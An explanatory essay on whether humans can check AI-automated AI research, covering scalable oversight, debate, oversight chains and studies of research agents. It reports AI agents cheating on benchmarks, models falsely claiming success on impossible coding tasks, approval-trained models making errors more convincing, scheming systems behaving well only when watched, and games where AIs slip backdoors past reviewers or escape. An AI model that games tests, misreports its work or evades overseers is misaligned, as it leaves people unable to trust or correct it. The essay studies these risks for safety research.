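The paper's calibration doesn't use measurements of the generator–verifier gap. The paper does expect AI to speed up research most where results are easy to check, such as making models run more efficiently, and to help less with designing new model architectures, where results are harder to check. This could produce a growth spurt that soon stalls. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of the computing power, and AI makes the easily checked one 100 times as efficient. Total use falls to 50.5% of its original level, so overall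 efficiency doesn't quite double. Any further acceleration would have to come from the other process.

Poor verification could also make the 9% estimate too high. Cunningham and colleagues derive it from reports of how much more productive engineers are with AI. They cite surveys in which technical workers estimate the effect at 1.4 to 2 times, and an Anthropic figure of about 4 times, but warn that such numbers are hard to interpret. If engineers count work as finished before anyone discovers its faults, these reports overstate how much research advances. Better AI verifiers would instead speed up research, since researchers would spend less time on results that turn out to be wrong.

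### Evidence from AI research itself

AI research is the work that matters most for self-improvement, and parts of it are easy to check. A program runs or crashes, and a new training method raises a benchmark score or doesn't. It is much harder to tell whether an experiment answers the right question, or whether a higher score will carry over to larger models.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on both kinds of task. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on research questions from two unpublished papers written for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar outcome.

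The results suggest that carrying out a research project and producing findings that experts accept are separate abilities. But two cases are too few to show how often agents fail. Even if experts would accept three out of four such projects, they would reject two in a row about 6% of the time. The judges had also worked on the same questions, which made them well qualified to spot mistakes but may have made them less open to a different approach.

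Published research systems often leave outsiders with little to check. Ding and colleagues examined 24 working systems, most based on language models, and found that 83% had released code. Only 38% had released the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run, and the same share reported any method for checking that their findings were new. Nine systems could act on their own results in a loop without a person. Only one of these had outside validation within the loop, and it predated language-model agents. In seven of the others, the loop reran steps mechanically. The survey covers public systems, so AI companies may have better checks internally.

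According to an automation index Anthropic published in September 2026, Claude "led" less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. Claude still worked under human supervision. The index measures who led the work, not whether the results were right, so the increase could reflect better research, greater willingness to delegate, or both.

Anthropic also used its own models for the ratings, as it acknowledges. Models can rate their own work too highly, and overestimating Claude's contribution would inflate the 26%. A constant bias would be unlikely to produce such a large rise by itself, but a change in the rating model or in the records it read might. Outside researchers could check for bias by rating a sample of the same projects without seeing the model's ratings. They could also follow the projects for several months and count how many of the findings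 held up.

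## What do the trends imply for human oversight?

As AI systems do more of the research on their own successors, people need to know whether that research is correct. Mistakes matter most in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, because they could lead a company to release a dangerous system it believes is safe.

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, has argued for years that people can do this checking. His argument, set out in the 2022 essay *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, has three steps:

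1. Evaluating work is easier than producing it for most tasks that matter, including alignment research.
2. AI assistance makes evaluation easier still.
3. People can therefore supervise systems that outperform them.

Leike claims only that people with AI help have an advantage over "similarly smart" AI systems, which leaves open how they would do against much smarter ones. His plan is to build an AI researcher about as good as human experts, check its work, and have it find ways to align a more capable successor. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a 2023 podcast interview, he describes repeating this until some later system can align a superintelligence. People therefore have to judge expert-level research at the start, and each generation of AI has to help judge the next.

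### Is alignment research easier to evaluate than to produce?

Leike's examples include spectators, who can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers, who can compare smartphones they could never build. His most relevant example is peer review at NeurIPS, where he estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and its four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet separate committees judging the same papers agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject.

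That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree 62.5% of the time, mostly by rejecting the same papers. Agreement also doesn't show that the reviewers were right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that light waves were supposed to travel through. Physicists widely accepted it in the 19th century without evidence, and gave it up only after experiments and Einstein's special relativity.

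Leike also argues that if the premise were false, someone who solved the alignment problem couldn't convince anyone else, so every developer would have to solve it again. This would be a problem even for research done entirely by people. The argument is a good reason to think that people can evaluate some alignment research, but work by AI systems may still be harder to judge. In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that people who read a colleague's paper often know something about the colleague, for instance that she is trying to do good research and not just to please her reviewers. They may have no such evidence about an AI system, so they have to rely more on the paper itself. Experts also disagree about which existing human research is good.

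Leike's essay lists exceptions to the premise that checking work is easier than producing it. For example, signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Work designed to fool a reviewer may also be much harder to check than honest work, as Wentworth argued against Christiano. If the reviewer can't safely run a program, reviewing it may lose much of its advantage over writing one. Leike thinks rewriting the code from scratch could then be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

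### Research that experiments can test

The premise is more plausible for some parts of alignment research than for others. Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. For some research, the main question is whether a number, such as a benchmark score, went up. In what he calls normal science, people also have to judge whether an experiment was worth doing and what its results mean, but further experiments or mathematical proofs can settle many disagreements. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or thinking about the distant future, people can only think and argue, and they have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

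Much alignment research is experimental, and Carlsmith expects that people can evaluate it about as well as they evaluate biology or physics. The conceptual parts include describing threats that no existing system poses, choosing an overall strategy, and deciding whether the evidence shows that a system is safe. He suggests automating the experimental work first, then using it to develop better ways of checking the conceptual work.

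*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how well AI agents do the experimental kind. It covered ten known faults in language models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and claims that a source doesn't support. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing training methods, trying them on a small model and sharing the results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The agents tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks at once.

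As with relative selection gain, the researchers scored each method on each benchmark by the share of the possible improvement it achieved. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve on even one benchmark. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Models trained with these methods did better than the untrained models in almost all of the open-ended audits, in which an AI auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. The agents needed several benchmarks, because the improvement didn't carry over when they optimised for only one.

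For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the researchers' best method on all seven faults the researchers worked on. Anthropic reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the researchers closed 20%.

The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score is the best of about 150. The best of many noisy scores tends to overstate how good the method is. If 150 methods were equally good and the typical random error in a score were three points, the winner would look about eight points better than it was. That is too little to explain the result for deception, but the agents' ability to revise their ideas may explain much of it.

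Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In the other attempts, agents copied a benchmark's format in their training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of the methods that the researchers reported came from confirmed cheating. But Claude Opus 4.8 also approved the agents' code and reviewed the suspected cases, so the 2.4% excludes any cheating that the model failed to detect in its own work.

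In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reported that AI agents also outperformed human researchers on a problem closer to oversight, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

Both studies support Leike's first premise for research that has a measurable goal. But people had already chosen the goal and how to measure it, and that choice requires much of the difficult judgement. A good score on tests of deception doesn't show that a more capable model won't deceive people in ways the tests don't cover. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and that agents have nothing to optimise against when a fault is rare or unknown.

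Bowkis and colleagues think the experimental work also requires judgement. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide what to look for, how to set up the situation and how to interpret the response. Someone then has to combine many such results into an estimate of whether the next system is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues its own goals. They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if every study is correct.

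Suppose the probability that an AI is scheming starts at 50%, and each of ten studies halves the odds. If the studies are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten depend on one assumption that still has a 10% chance of being false, and the studies provide no information if it is false, the probability is about 5%, roughly fifty times as high. A reviewer who checked each study separately would miss this difference.

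### Does AI assistance make people better judges?

For the second premise, Leike's essay relies on the 2022 experiments by Saunders and colleagues, in which a model's critiques helped people find 50% more flaws. The task wasn't hard for people, and Leike suspects they may not have been very careful without help. The result is therefore weak evidence about work that people struggle to understand. Finding more flaws also improves the verdict only if they include the ones that matter.

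Debate is a more ambitious kind of help, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. A judge who couldn't find the mistake in a long argument might recognise it once the opposing system has pointed to the faulty step.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* tested how debate results change as models become more capable, using AI models as both debaters and judges. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. Two other sets of questions gave similar results. On a fourth, neither judges nor debaters improved much.

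This is encouraging for debate, but human judges might not benefit in the same way as AI judges. Debate can also fail if the debaters cooperate to mislead the judge, or if the wrong side is easier to argue. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could judge new research in string theory, even if they divided the task and listened to AI systems debate it. He suggests that string theorists might be in the same position when faced with superhuman string theory.

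In his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reports that his team spent much of 2025 on scalable oversight for hard tasks without clear criteria and made little progress. His best guess is that the tasks for which they had labels don't benefit from reasoning. Even so, he is more optimistic about alignment than before. He expects that alignment researchers will be able to understand what a human-level AI researcher is doing, because the work is in their own field.

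Training can make it harder for people to check AI work. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed that training a model on human approval made its wrong answers more convincing to the people evaluating them. As with the verifiers discussed earlier, training favours the errors that human evaluators accept. The experiment is now old, but the same incentive exists wherever developers train on human approval.

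Bowkis and colleagues expect the same pressure to affect AI-generated research, so that a growing share of the remaining errors will be ones reviewers miss. They also expect mistakes that no human researcher would make and no reviewer would think to look for. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model taking the test. Because agents can produce so much research, reviewers may also have less time for each result.

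Many AI errors are still easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. People can recognise these failures because they know the tasks have no solution, but on an open research question they don't know whether a solution exists.

AI assistance could compensate for all this if a person and an AI assistant together improve at checking work faster than the generator improves at producing it.

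### Chains of overseers

The third step of the argument concerns systems that are much more capable than their overseers. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* makes the most explicit numerical projection for this case. It applies the Elo ratings described earlier to four games, each between an overseer and the system it oversees (the target). General ability is a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The straight-line rise in game ratings has a floor, where the model is too weak to play, and a ceiling, where more ability no longer helps. The overseer's chance of winning is

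P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((target's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. If it is 400 points behind, it wins one contest in eleven, or about 9%.

Overseers can also work in a chain. The first checks a slightly stronger system, which then checks a stronger one, and so on up to the final target. Every check has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance when the target is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, using the number of steps that maximizes it.

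| Game | The overseer wins if | Whose rating rises faster with general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | The judge picks the correct side | The overseer's | 51.7% |
| Mafia | The group votes out the player secretly working against it | The overseer's | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | The target fails to get a working hidden fault past the reviewer | The target's | 10.0% |
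| Wargames | The AI in a simulated crisis fails to escape | The overseer's | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games at least partly because a judge who picked a side at random would be right 50% of the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games.

The success rates are low because the overseer is 400 points behind in general ability. This is consistent with the third column, where overseers gain more from general ability than the other side does in three of the games. Oversight in those games would get easier if both sides improved by the same amount.

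Backdoor Code also gives a more hopeful result than the error-detection experiments by Zhou and colleagues. Stronger models won more often mainly because more of their hidden faults worked. The reviewer was no more likely to miss a working fault if a stronger model had written it.

To see when a chain helps, suppose that each extra point of general ability adds one point to both ratings, and that the target is 400 points ahead of the overseer in general ability. The table compares two cases, one where the overseer starts level with the target in the game itself and one where it starts 400 points behind.

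| Steps | Overseer starts level | Overseer starts 400 points behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 58% | 6% |
| 3 | 56% | 3% |
| 5 | 48% | 1% |

With two steps, the first overseer checks a system halfway up in general ability, whose rating as a target is 200 points below the final target's. An overseer that started level with the final target is therefore 200 points ahead of the halfway system and wins 76% of the time. The halfway system then checks the final target. Its rating as an overseer is 200 points above the first overseer's, so it also wins 76% of the time. Both checks succeed 58% of the time. If the first overseer started 400 points behind, the overseer at each step is 200 points behind, so the chance of success is 24% per step and 6% overall.

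Oversight depends on how well an overseer does against a target of equal general ability. The overseer would be 400 points ahead of such a target in the middle column and level with it in the last. Leike claims that people with AI help have such an advantage over similarly capable systems. A small advantage isn't enough, because each extra step adds another chance of failure. In this example, two steps beat one only if the overseer would win at least 73% of its contests against an equally capable target.

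These figures come from lines fitted to single contests, since no chains were run. The calculations treat the steps as independent and leave out the ceiling on ratings. The models were also following instructions to deceive, and a system with harmful goals of its own may behave differently. People have no rating on this scale, so nobody knows how many points separate a human overseer from a superhuman system.

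Even a high success rate may not be enough if developers have to repeat oversight. If each round has a 99% chance of success and the rounds are independent, the chance that 69 rounds all succeed is about 50%.

Chen and colleagues ran an early experiment that resembles one short link in such a chain. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable (158 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, against 156). The best result scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. However, Sonnet 5 had optimised for that same audit, which the researchers had supplied. The experiment shows that a weaker model can improve a stronger one by a given measure, but deciding whether the stronger model is safe also requires knowing how far to trust that measure.

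### Oversight plans under the three forecasts

If the gap widens, developers could rely mainly on human judgement with AI assistance. Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to test this approach before anyone depends on it. Non-experts could use AI help to judge work that experts can score, or people and AI systems could try to reproduce research finished after the models' training cutoff. The tests would need to measure how often assisted people catch errors, especially errors designed to fool them. A low error rate among accepted work wouldn't be enough, because it can come almost entirely from the generator's accuracy, as in the earlier calculation.

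If the gap varies by task, it would be safer to restrict AI systems to work with a reliable check, such as formal proofs or experiments with a clear measure of success. *Alignment is not solved* suggests that this could still speed up alignment research a great deal. Leike says decisions based on research taste take up only a small fraction of his team's time, so automating the engineering would free people to do much more. But people would still have to judge whether the results add up to a safe system, and they would have far more results to consider. Chen and colleagues also expect some faults to appear only when agents work for days at a time, which would make each experiment slow. Research that makes models more capable gets feedback more easily, so alignment research could fall behind.

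If the gap closes, inspecting a system's work will no longer reveal much about whether the work is right. Overseers would then have to rely more on how the system was built, which Carlsmith calls process-focused evaluation. Someone who can't check a string theory textbook might still trust it because they know who wrote it. For an AI system, comparable evidence could come from its training, its internal workings, and its behaviour on tasks that people can check. But it is hard to know whether good behaviour on those tasks carries over to tasks that people can't check.

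Bowkis and colleagues object that this can't be measured directly without a way to judge work that people can't check. A scheming system makes the problem worse, because it could behave well whenever it expects a check. Carlsmith therefore considers detecting and preventing scheming especially important for this approach. Researchers can practise on models deliberately trained to have a known fault, and count how often their methods find it. They still have to judge whether a fault that arose by accident in a more capable system would be as easy to find.
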